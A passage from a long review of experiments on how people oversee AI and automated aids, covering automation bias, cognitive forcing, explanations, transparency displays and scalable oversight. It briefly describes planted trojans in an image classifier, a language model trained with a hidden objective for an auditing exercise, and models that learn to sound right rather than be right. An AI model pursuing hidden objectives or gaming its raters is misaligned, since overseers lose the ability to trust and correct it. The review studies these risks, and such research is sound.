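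These mistakes call for different remedies. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight should rely on it more, especially when it detects something she has not. One who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, when the two overlap, should become less confident than she now does when its assessment matches hers. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address the first mistake but might make the second worse.

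Agarwal and colleagues conclude, on grounds of accuracy, that unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who uses the AI. Where the law requires a person to oversee the AI, cases that go to the AI alone would need some other check, since radiologists would no longer oversee them.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people less careful. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and randomly assigned them AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, were more likely to accept its recommendations automatically, and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI.

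In the flight simulators, more reliable automation made people worse at catching failures, but it could still make the whole system safer. Dell'Acqua's result is more troubling because the better AI led to worse decisions overall. In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, a recruiter who accepts every answer from an 85% accurate AI is right 85% of the time. Another recruiter uses a 75% accurate AI but corrects 60% of its errors and wrongly changes 4% of its right answers, so she is right 87% of the time.

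The second recruiter has to be very good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Most participants in the other experiments were not that good, so one shouldn't expect a worse AI to improve decisions in general. Dell'Acqua found that the result came mostly from experienced recruiters, which makes sense because they have the most to contribute when they pay attention. But this was one experiment on one hiring task, and he circulated it as a working paper.

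Effort can't explain all the results in this section, because the clinicians in the six-setting experiments had to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and still rejected a good deal of useful advice.

### What happens when the task is harder

People should rely more on advice when a task is harder, because they know less and the advice is worth more to them. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, notes that tasks people find difficult may raise their baseline reliance on AI. It concludes that results from such tasks may not apply to tasks where people do better than the AI, and vice versa.

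Experiments are difficult to compare because researchers have rarely measured complexity, as Sara Salimzadeh, Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju showed in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (2023). Their survey scored the tasks in earlier experiments on three kinds of complexity from the organisational researcher Robert Wood. Component complexity is how many separate actions and pieces of information a task involves, coordinative complexity is how those parts depend on one another, and dynamic complexity is how much they change over time. For example, reading one X-ray has little dynamic complexity, while running a chemical plant has a great deal.

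The same three researchers then had 258 people plan trips with advice from an AI (*Dealing with Uncertainty*, 2024). They varied how much information each task contained and how uncertain its outcome was. On complex and uncertain tasks, participants relied on the AI more, but less appropriately. Their trust in the AI did not change detectably.

People relied on the AI more when the task was hard but didn't trust it more, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change. However, trip planning by online participants is quite different from medical diagnosis, and one experiment can't show which kinds of complexity increase reliance.

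Studies disagree about how task complexity affects people's trust in AI. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), a paper mainly about attacks on AI systems, summarises some studies that found more trust on simple tasks, others that found more on complex ones, and several that found the least at moderate complexity. Different kinds of complexity may explain some of the disagreement. The studies also used different AIs, and people may reasonably trust a system less on tasks they expect to be hard for it too.

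How hard the advice is to check probably affects oversight more directly than how hard the task is. A misprint in a long document, for example, is hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody has pointed to the line. A pathologist can roughly estimate tumour cells in seconds, but verifying the AI's figure would mean counting them, which takes too long for routine work. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that gives the difficulty of checking as a possible reason why automation bias appears even when people have only one task. This also fits the space-capsule experiment, where users of the most automated aid skipped checks mainly on the faults that took the most work to verify.

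None of the medical experiments above varied complexity while keeping the participants and the AI the same. For instance, the knee-scan and spinal X-ray experiments showed very different gains, but they also involved different specialists and numbers of cases.

### When the advice arrives

If early advice stops people from thinking, a designer could make them think first. Medical educators use the term "cognitive forcing" for techniques that interrupt a quick, intuitive judgement, such as a rule to consider another diagnosis. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

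"To Trust or to Think" (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of holding back an AI's advice, using 199 people who chose ingredient substitutions to make a meal healthier. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't.

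People may find ways around features they dislike, so the trade-off with popularity could limit their use. But some professionals already choose to work this way. In the interviews behind *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians who had tried a decision aid said they preferred to make a full assessment first and then use the system to question it. Others started from the system's recommendation.

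Buçinca and colleagues reported the results for the three designs together, so it is hard to tell which one worked. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the ideas separately. Participants saw two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

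In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer alongside half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it only 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People did slightly better with the advice always on the screen when the AI was right, and somewhat better having to ask for it when the AI was wrong, though chance could explain the second difference. When people asked for the advice, they tended to follow it, presumably because they were already unsure.

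In another experiment, 86 people worked without advice, with advice beside every pair, and with advice that appeared only if their first answer contradicted the AI. The table compares the two kinds of advice. The last three rows follow from figures Kokje and colleagues report.

| | Advice beside every pair | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% of all pairs | 4.0% |
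| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% of all pairs | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice | not applicable | 1.9% of all pairs |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| AI's errors caught | 72% | 62% |
| AI's right answers overruled | 6.0% | 4.3% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The first experiment partly supports this, but in the table, people who saw advice only after disagreeing with the AI rejected right advice less often and also accepted wrong advice less often. They still caught fewer of the AI's errors, because when they made the same mistake as the AI, nothing appeared to make them reconsider.

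The conclusion about under-reliance comes partly from comparing how often people agreed with the advice they saw. This comparison is not quite fair, because advice that appears only after a disagreement always contradicts the person's decision, whereas advice beside every pair mostly confirms what the person would have said anyway. Kokje and colleagues note that once the cases of initial agreement are included, people agreed with the AI more often under the delayed arrangement.

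The overall scores also follow the rule from the theory section. To beat a 92.5% accurate AI working alone, an overseer must be more than about 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. People who got advice beside every pair fell just short of this ratio. People who got advice after disagreement were about 14 times as likely, so their average accuracy was slightly above the AI's. But the difference in overall accuracy between the two arrangements was not significant.

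Participants also had few AI errors to catch, because the AI was 92.5% accurate. It was wrong on nine of the 120 pairs, and each participant saw only three of those under each arrangement. A different nine pairs might give a different catch rate. The participants were also not professionals, although the researchers offered a bonus to the best performers.

Showing overseers only their disagreements with the AI saves them time and spares them some bad advice, but it hides the mistakes they share with the AI, which is a serious drawback for a safety check. It assumes that when the overseer and the AI agree, both are right, and this is a poor assumption when they find the same cases hard.

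### Trusting and distrustful participants

Bailey's more trusting participants were worse at monitoring automation, but the advice experiments don't show that distrust helps in general. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2024 face-matching experiment by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock in which people with more trust in automation gained more from the AI's help. When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, as automated face matching often is, relying on it more should improve their results. The experiment doesn't show that the same people would do well with a poor AI.

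General attitudes may not predict behaviour. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither how reliable the physicians thought the AI was nor how they felt about AI in general significantly predicted whom they treated. However, the physicians answered the reliability questions after the 60 patients, so their answers may partly reflect what happened during the task. The researchers also suggest that people may have automatic attitudes that a questionnaire doesn't reveal.

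Confidence in one's own judgement was a better predictor among the pathologists, but still a weak one. Those with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, moved less towards the AI's advice. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance was about 0.18 lower in the most experienced group than in the least experienced, but the link with confidence was barely significant. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this independence could protect experts against bad advice but also keep them from using good advice. They do not report whether the experienced experts were better at telling good advice from bad.

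These results are all correlations, with the same problems as those from the flight simulators. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of their own that comes closer to a causal test. They gave participants in a face-matching task an AI of constant accuracy but told them different things about how accurate it was. Participants followed the AI more when they thought it was highly accurate.

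So a designer can make people rely on an AI more or less just by changing what she tells them about it. Whether the more sceptical participants became better overseers depends on which advice they stopped following. If an AI is right 92.5% of the time and a warning leads people to reject one more in every 20 of its right answers, the share of its errors they catch would have to rise by about 62 percentage points to keep their accuracy the same.

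## Experiments on explanations, confidence scores and interpretable models

Telling people how accurate an AI is can change how often they follow it, but it doesn't tell them which answers to reject. Designers add explanations and confidence scores to help people identify those answers. In the earlier notation, these would ideally raise *q*, the rate at which an overseer overturns wrong answers, without lowering *p*, the rate at which she accepts right ones. But they also give her more to read, and a plausible explanation of a wrong answer may persuade her that the answer is right.

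### What an aid can show

Experiments have mostly tested five kinds of display:

- Feature weights show how much each piece of information adds to or subtracts from an estimate, such as $350,000 for each bathroom in an apartment.
- Highlighted inputs mark the parts of a text or image that most influenced the output, such as the word "delicious" in a beer review that the AI classed as positive.
- Written reasons argue for the answer in ordinary sentences.
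- Confidence scores give an estimated chance that the answer is right. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right.
- Some models are simple enough to follow by hand. An overseer with a short formula in front of her can work out the output herself.

Highlights often come from a program separate from the classifier. One popular method, LIME, removes different words from a text, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The display then highlights the words with the largest weights. These words influenced the classifier's answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

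### Seeing inside a model that prices apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model.

The model used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Participants saw either a clear model that showed its weights or a black box that gave only its estimate. In the first two experiments, another group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the four versions of the model gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

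In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices. They then saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had unusual layouts, one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the other with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom however many bedrooms there were, so its estimates for both were much too high.

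People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box. They reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, which again shows that people can trust a model more without relying on it more. People with any version of the model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model alone.

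This pattern reversed for the unusual apartments. For the real two-bathroom apartment, whose price was known, people without a model made smaller errors than people with one, and people with a clear model made larger errors than people with a black box. For the invented three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the model's excessive estimate.

The later experiments tried to explain why.

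| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of showing the weights on odd apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about odd apartments | People corrected the model less without the warning, with no detectable difference when they got it |

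Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people busy with the model's weights overlook the strange combination of rooms because of information overload. This explanation fits the third experiment, where people had already looked at each apartment by themselves, and the fourth, where a message pointed out the strange combination. It also fits an unplanned analysis in which the clear eight-feature model, which had the busiest display, produced the worst results on ordinary apartments.

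"Overload" seems a strong word for the fourth experiment, though, because the clear model used only two features. Perhaps the weights also gave people a reason to accept the price. Two extra bathrooms at $350,000 each add $700,000, and someone who follows that sum may not ask whether a one-bedroom apartment needs three bathrooms. A warning would help whether people were overloaded or persuaded by the weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the two.

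In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price just before they saw the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates that were closer to the prediction, probably because they had learned the model's weights from earlier cases. The researchers call this a potential benefit of simple models, and it may be one for people learning to price apartments. But it could make overseers worse at catching errors, since someone who has learned the model's formula will tend to make the model's mistakes. A clear model can therefore increase the overlap between the person and the aid, as discussed in the theory section.

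These experiments tested members of the public on one kind of task with one model. A property valuer might have noticed the bathrooms at once. But the experiments were large, the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the harm appeared in three of the four experiments.

### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

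The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative, using either 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school entrance test. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that either LIME or one of the researchers had chosen. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

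On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores reached 89%, better than either alone (synergy). People who also saw highlights explaining the AI's chosen answer reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two tasks also showed synergy, and explanations again added no detectable benefit beyond the confidence score. Explanations by a human expert did not significantly help either.

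The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, these effects cancel if people lose 5.25 percentage points of accuracy on its wrong answers for every point they gain on its right ones. An explanation could therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged while making overseers much worse at catching errors.

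Explaining the two most likely answers, instead of only the AI's choice, seemed to reduce this problem, but it also reduced the benefit when the AI was right. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing both explanations only when the AI's confidence was low. This made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, perhaps because people who doubt an answer still have to find a better one.

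Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people with an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people with only the confidence score. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so perhaps the explanation's highlights made the AI's mistakes obvious. On the other tasks, the cases the AI got wrong were more likely to be hard for people too.

The confidence score was unusually informative in this study. The researchers had recalibrated it, and in each set of 50 reviews the AI was right on 24 of the 25 with the highest confidence but only 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the first 25, ignored them on the rest and got 82% of those right would score 89%, the same as the group shown confidence scores, although she would miss the one confident error. In practice she would probably score a little lower, because reviews that are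 hard for the AI may be hard for her too. A badly calibrated score would help her much less.

In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, 42% mentioned the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check its reasoning. Some said they had used the highlights to skim the reviews faster. On all three tasks, more people called the AI useful with selective explanations by an expert than with only a confidence score. A designer who judged accuracy by what users liked would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

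In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations of correct AI advice lowered people's performance during the task. People also learned faulty reasoning from the explanations, and it persisted when the AI was no longer available. An audit that checks only whether the AI's answers are right would not detect these effects.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

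Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such results come from a narrow range of tasks. Reading the AI's argument about a logic question may take as much effort as answering the question, and people will often skip checking when it is no easier than doing the job themselves. The researchers expect people to check more when an explanation makes checking much easier than solving the problem, or when a mistake has worse consequences for them.

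In one study, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer. Others also saw its route, either as a highlighted line through the maze or as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted line was more useful when the task was harder. It made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but in large mazes (50 by 50), people with the line accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Without an explanation, a harder task also increased over-reliance, with people accepting more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones.

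The written directions did not help in mazes of any size. They gave the same route as the highlighted line, but people had to trace it step by step. So the amount of information on the screen matters less than how much work an overseer must do to find a mistake using that information.

In another experiment, people over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check that always finds the right answer adds 10 cents to the expected bonus at the higher rate, but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Participants in these studies usually earn $4 for about 20 minutes, so those sums are worth 30 seconds and 0.6 seconds of work, which makes skipping checks at the lower rate quite reasonable.

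In the most extreme version, the line turned blue where the AI's route had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but each was shown only three, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several per cent. A program that can detect an illegal move could also reject the route itself, and nobody would need to check it.

Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations, because an unbroken route to an exit proves that the exit is right, and a route through a wall proves that the AI's reasoning has failed. Highlighted words in a review don't prove that the review is positive, since a negative review can contain plenty of praise. An outline on a mammogram falls in between. It shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow is a cancer, and it doesn't help her find a cancer the software has missed. The maze experiments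 are therefore encouraging for oversight with aids that produce something close to a proof, such as a calculation with visible steps, but much less so for aids that only give reasons.

### Displays that show what automation is doing

Researchers who study control rooms and vehicles use the word "transparency" for displays that show an automated system's activities, reasoning or limits. Their studies of these displays have had more favourable results than the apartment and review experiments.

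Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. In some, operators with a more transparent display were better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A general change in trust would not produce that pattern, since it would improve one and worsen the other.

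In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment in which novices controlled uncrewed vehicles with an aid's advice, transparency improved their use of the advice but information about the aid's confidence did not. This is nearly the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. A transparent display can show an operator what a plan overlooks, such as a vehicle that is short of fuel, whereas a confidence score indicates only that the plan may be wrong. Seeing what was overlooked may matter more for plans than for a yes-or-no judgement about a review.

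Transparency may increase over-reliance even when it improves accuracy. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency improved accuracy and speed but also made people depend more on the automation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, likewise note that transparency usually improves accuracy but can bias people towards agreeing with advice.

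*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which professional nuclear-plant operators supervised better when they could see which automatic components were running, how these worked and how they affected one another. Automation can change the state of a valve or pump without the operator's involvement, so such a display also shows operators something about the plant itself.

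The benefit of transparency may not extend to automation that makes plans and acts more like a colleague. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, think transparency is promising for individual plant components but advise caution about applying it to such "agent-oriented" systems. An operator only has to read whether a valve is under automatic control, but a system's explanation of why it chose one plan over another is longer, and the operator has to judge it as well as read it.

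The maritime evidence doesn't clearly show that longer explanations overload people. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. Navigators know what to look for in a traffic picture, whereas the people who priced apartments were new to their model. Interpreting a display is also easier than catching a wrong manoeuvre during a busy watch.

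### Looking for faults in a neural network

The models in the apartment experiments were short formulas. A modern neural network can have billions of weights, so nobody can read it like a short formula, and researchers build interpretability tools to show parts of what it has learned. Researchers can test whether these tools help by planting a fault in a network and checking whether people using the tools find it.

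In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools could reveal faults they had planted in an image classifier. Each of the 12 faults, called trojans, made the classifier give a chosen wrong label when a particular trigger appeared in the picture. They tried 16 tools that highlight the influential parts of an image, and these often failed to pick out the trigger even in pictures that contained it. Other tools generate new images that push the classifier towards a chosen label. People looked at these images and tried to identify the trigger from a list of options. Their success varied greatly between tools and kinds of trigger.

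This test was easier than real fault-finding because participants knew there was a fault and had the right answer in front of them. An auditor of a real system has neither advantage. If a tool fails under these conditions, there is reason to doubt that it would work in practice, but success is weaker evidence that it would.

A 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, was closer to a real audit. They trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send the model messages failed. The exercise shows that people with enough access can find a planted objective. It does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because there were only four teams and the successful ones could combine several methods,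 including searching the training data.

How people use a tool may matter as much as what it displays. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a structured procedure for reviewing an AI's decisions, based on the reviews soldiers hold after an operation. Participants who followed it found faults more effectively. Bansal's participants, by contrast, did not have to read the explanations closely, and many skimmed them.

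### When extra detail helps

An overseer can use an explanation to catch errors only if explanations for wrong answers look different from explanations for right ones, and she can see the difference. If an explanation shows a route going through a wall, she can easily see the error. Whether she can spot an error in highlighted words or a written argument depends partly on what she already knows, because without knowledge of the field she has little to check the explanation against. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that explanations helped, and they make the similar point that people find it difficult to check an opaque prediction against their own knowledge of the field.

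A detailed explanation also has to save the overseer more work than it creates. In the three experiments of *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*, explanations helped people retrace a system's reasoning but made their task more complex. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details until the overseer asks for them. But participants in the face-matching experiment described earlier asked for the AI's advice only 27% of the time when they had to press a key to see it, so an overseer might never open an explanation that would have revealed an error.

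A more direct approach is to tell people where the aid tends to fail. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that this improved the joint performance of people and an AI in controlling a changing process. A hypothetical example shows why it might. Suppose four-fifths of cases are familiar, and an aid is right on 98% of those and 58% of the unfamiliar ones, or 90% overall. The overseer is right on 75% of both kinds, and her errors are independent of the aid's.

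If she knows which cases are unfamiliar, she can follow the aid on the familiar ones and ignore it on the rest. She then scores 93.4%, catches 63% of the aid's errors and replaces only about 3% of its right answers with wrong ones. If she had simply distrusted the aid in general, she would have rejected far more right answers to catch that many errors. But she gains only if she is more accurate than the aid on unfamiliar cases. If she were only 50% accurate on those, she would do better to follow the aid on every case.

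People can also learn an aid's weaknesses from experience if they find out which answers were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that explanations produced better results in studies that gave such feedback, though the comparison is only correlational. Where feedback is slow or absent, as in cancer screening, somebody has to look for the weaknesses in advance.

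Reading a model's weights can help researchers find where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their odd apartments by looking at how much the model's price estimate rose with each bathroom. Seeing the weights made participants worse at correcting the model, but a plain warning about those apartments improved people's estimates. So a model's weights may be more useful to the person who audits it and writes the warnings than to the overseer who has to judge the next case.

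## Experiments on people checking the output of language models

People often check language models' answers to produce training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those rated highly. If raters approve wrong answers that sound right, the developer ends up training the model to sound right. Rating also gets harder as models improve, because raters have to judge answers on subjects where the model may be more accurate than they are.

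Developers have therefore built AI aids for raters. They call research on how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task scalable oversight, or amplified oversight at Google DeepMind. In an early experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable model did much better than the model alone or than they had done unaided. That counts as synergy, which has been harder to achieve in later experiments with stronger models.

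### Fact-checking sentences from a chatbot

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves of experiments at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. In one example, Gemini explains why some lakes are green, and the rater checks its statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had voted on the correct label for each of the 1,918 sentences.

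The researchers also trained an AI to do the same job. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

In the first wave, 475 crowd workers rated the sentences without AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. A majority vote among several raters was more accurate than one rater (the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7%) but less accurate than the AI.

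The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote on the other 280 sentences. The raters were right on 71.3% of those sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%, better than either achieved alone. The gain was small because people decided only 15% of the cases. It may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

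This division of work limits how many errors people can catch. By the paper's figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that no rater would see, so even perfect raters would have missed more than half. Sending people the uncertain cases makes good use of their time, but it doesn't protect against mistakes the AI makes when it is confident.

### Evidence without a verdict

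The second wave tested whether the AI could help people with cases that were hard for the AI itself. One group worked unaided and nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output, with an average of about 72 people per group. Sophie Bridgers explains in her talk *Scalable Oversight* that her team looks separately at the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, because an average over both can hide over-reliance.

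The table shows how three of the groups did on the 280 uncertain sentences. Because each answer was either right or wrong, the middle columns correspond to *p* and *q* in the theory section. The 45% is a rough estimate from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where AI was right | Accuracy where AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
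| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made people much worse at catching its errors. All the aided groups had read warnings that the AI could be mistaken, but the warnings evidently did not prevent over-reliance.

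A quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotation has to reach her own conclusion, without the AI's argument for the wrong answer in front of her. The program that checked the AI's output also made sure that quotations were copied word for word from the search results, so raters didn't have to worry about invented ones.

The amount of information shown doesn't explain the results very well. Raters who saw only search results, without selected quotations, took the longest but were no more accurate than unaided raters. A verdict with a confidence score caused over-reliance, even though it is a very short display. A verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy where the AI was wrong, although the reduction was close to significant.

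The best display also depends on which cases people receive. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people shown reasoning and a verdict would be more accurate overall than people shown only evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. A designer who tested displays on all 1,918 sentences might therefore choose one that works badly on the 280 that people have to judge.

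The benefit of evidence may be due to chance. Evidence was the only one of the nine aids that significantly improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). If none of the aids had any effect, and treating the comparisons as independent, the chance that at least one would produce a result this extreme is roughly one in five. In another version of the experiment, accurate raters could double their hourly pay. Raters with evidence scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that chance could also explain. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the full reasoning and verdict, unlike the larger bonus in the maze experiments.

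### When raters have had practice

The researchers then repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to collect enough votes per sentence. Individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 75.1%, and a majority vote raised it to 84.5%. This gain was larger than the one individuals got from the evidence in the second wave. Using these votes for the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no aid.

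The extra two points may not be due to the evidence. People from the earlier waves could take part again, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped them. Results from the third wave support this explanation. Unaided raters from the same pool, who were by then more experienced, were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, only slightly less than the 75.1% with evidence. The combined system reached 90.3% with their majority votes and 90.5% with votes from raters who had evidence.

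In this third wave, evidence no longer made a detectable difference. The full display, with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, reduced individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence score, the reduction was not statistically significant.

One would expect this if practised raters find most of the useful evidence themselves. The aid's evidence then overlaps with theirs, and the aid mainly adds a verdict that is less reliable than their own. If a rater who is right 74.1% of the time copies a verdict that is right 60.5% of the time in three out of ten cases, picked at random, the rater will be right about 70% of the time. That matches the observed fall, but it doesn't prove that raters behaved this way.

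Practised raters judged these sentences better than the AI did, so more scepticism would probably have helped them. On the other 1,638 sentences it would have been a mistake, because the AI was right about 92% of the time and unaided raters about 84%. Distrust is therefore useful here only if the overseer knows which kind of sentence she is judging.

In this study, the effect of an aid's complexity therefore varied with the overseer's skill. The fullest display did not detectably reduce the overall accuracy of less practised raters, but it made more practised raters less accurate. However, the researchers did not assign practice at random. Less able raters may have left the pool between waves, in which case the third wave tested different people rather than the same people with more experience.

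### AI critics of code

Some aids look for faults in an answer instead of judging whether it is right. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Each comment contains a quoted piece of the code and a description of what is wrong with it, for example that a check meant to keep users inside one folder would also let them into folders with similar names.

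To train the critic, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. For comparison, other contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code, spending about 50 minutes on each review. The contractors who compared the reviews did not know whether a person or a model had written them. On code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred the models' reviews to the human ones 63% of the time. The models also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did.

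In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could edit it. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The edited reviews covered serious problems much more fully than reviews by contractors working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by contractors working alone.

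So the critic helped people find errors, while the people mainly removed its false alarms. Removing these is valuable because a rater who believes an invented bug will mark down good code. But people who rarely add bugs of their own to the critic's list are unlikely to find the ones it misses. There may have been little left to add in this experiment, and the result does not show whether contractors still searched the rest of the code.

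The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called "flawless". They left out the search step that normally picks the best of several candidate reviews. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with its comments available, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critic, they gave similarly poor ratings to 6%.

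These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of all answers, it would have uncovered serious problems in only 6% of the total. The contractors had also read the critic's argument, which may have misled some of them. The result still shows that a critic can draw people's attention to errors that an earlier rater missed.

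McAleese and colleagues did not train a new chatbot on the improved ratings to see whether it wrote better code. They assumed that it would, but they point out that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. Most of the code in the study was short. In a large program, a bug may involve several files, which would make the critic's comment much harder for a reviewer to verify.

### Debate before a human judge

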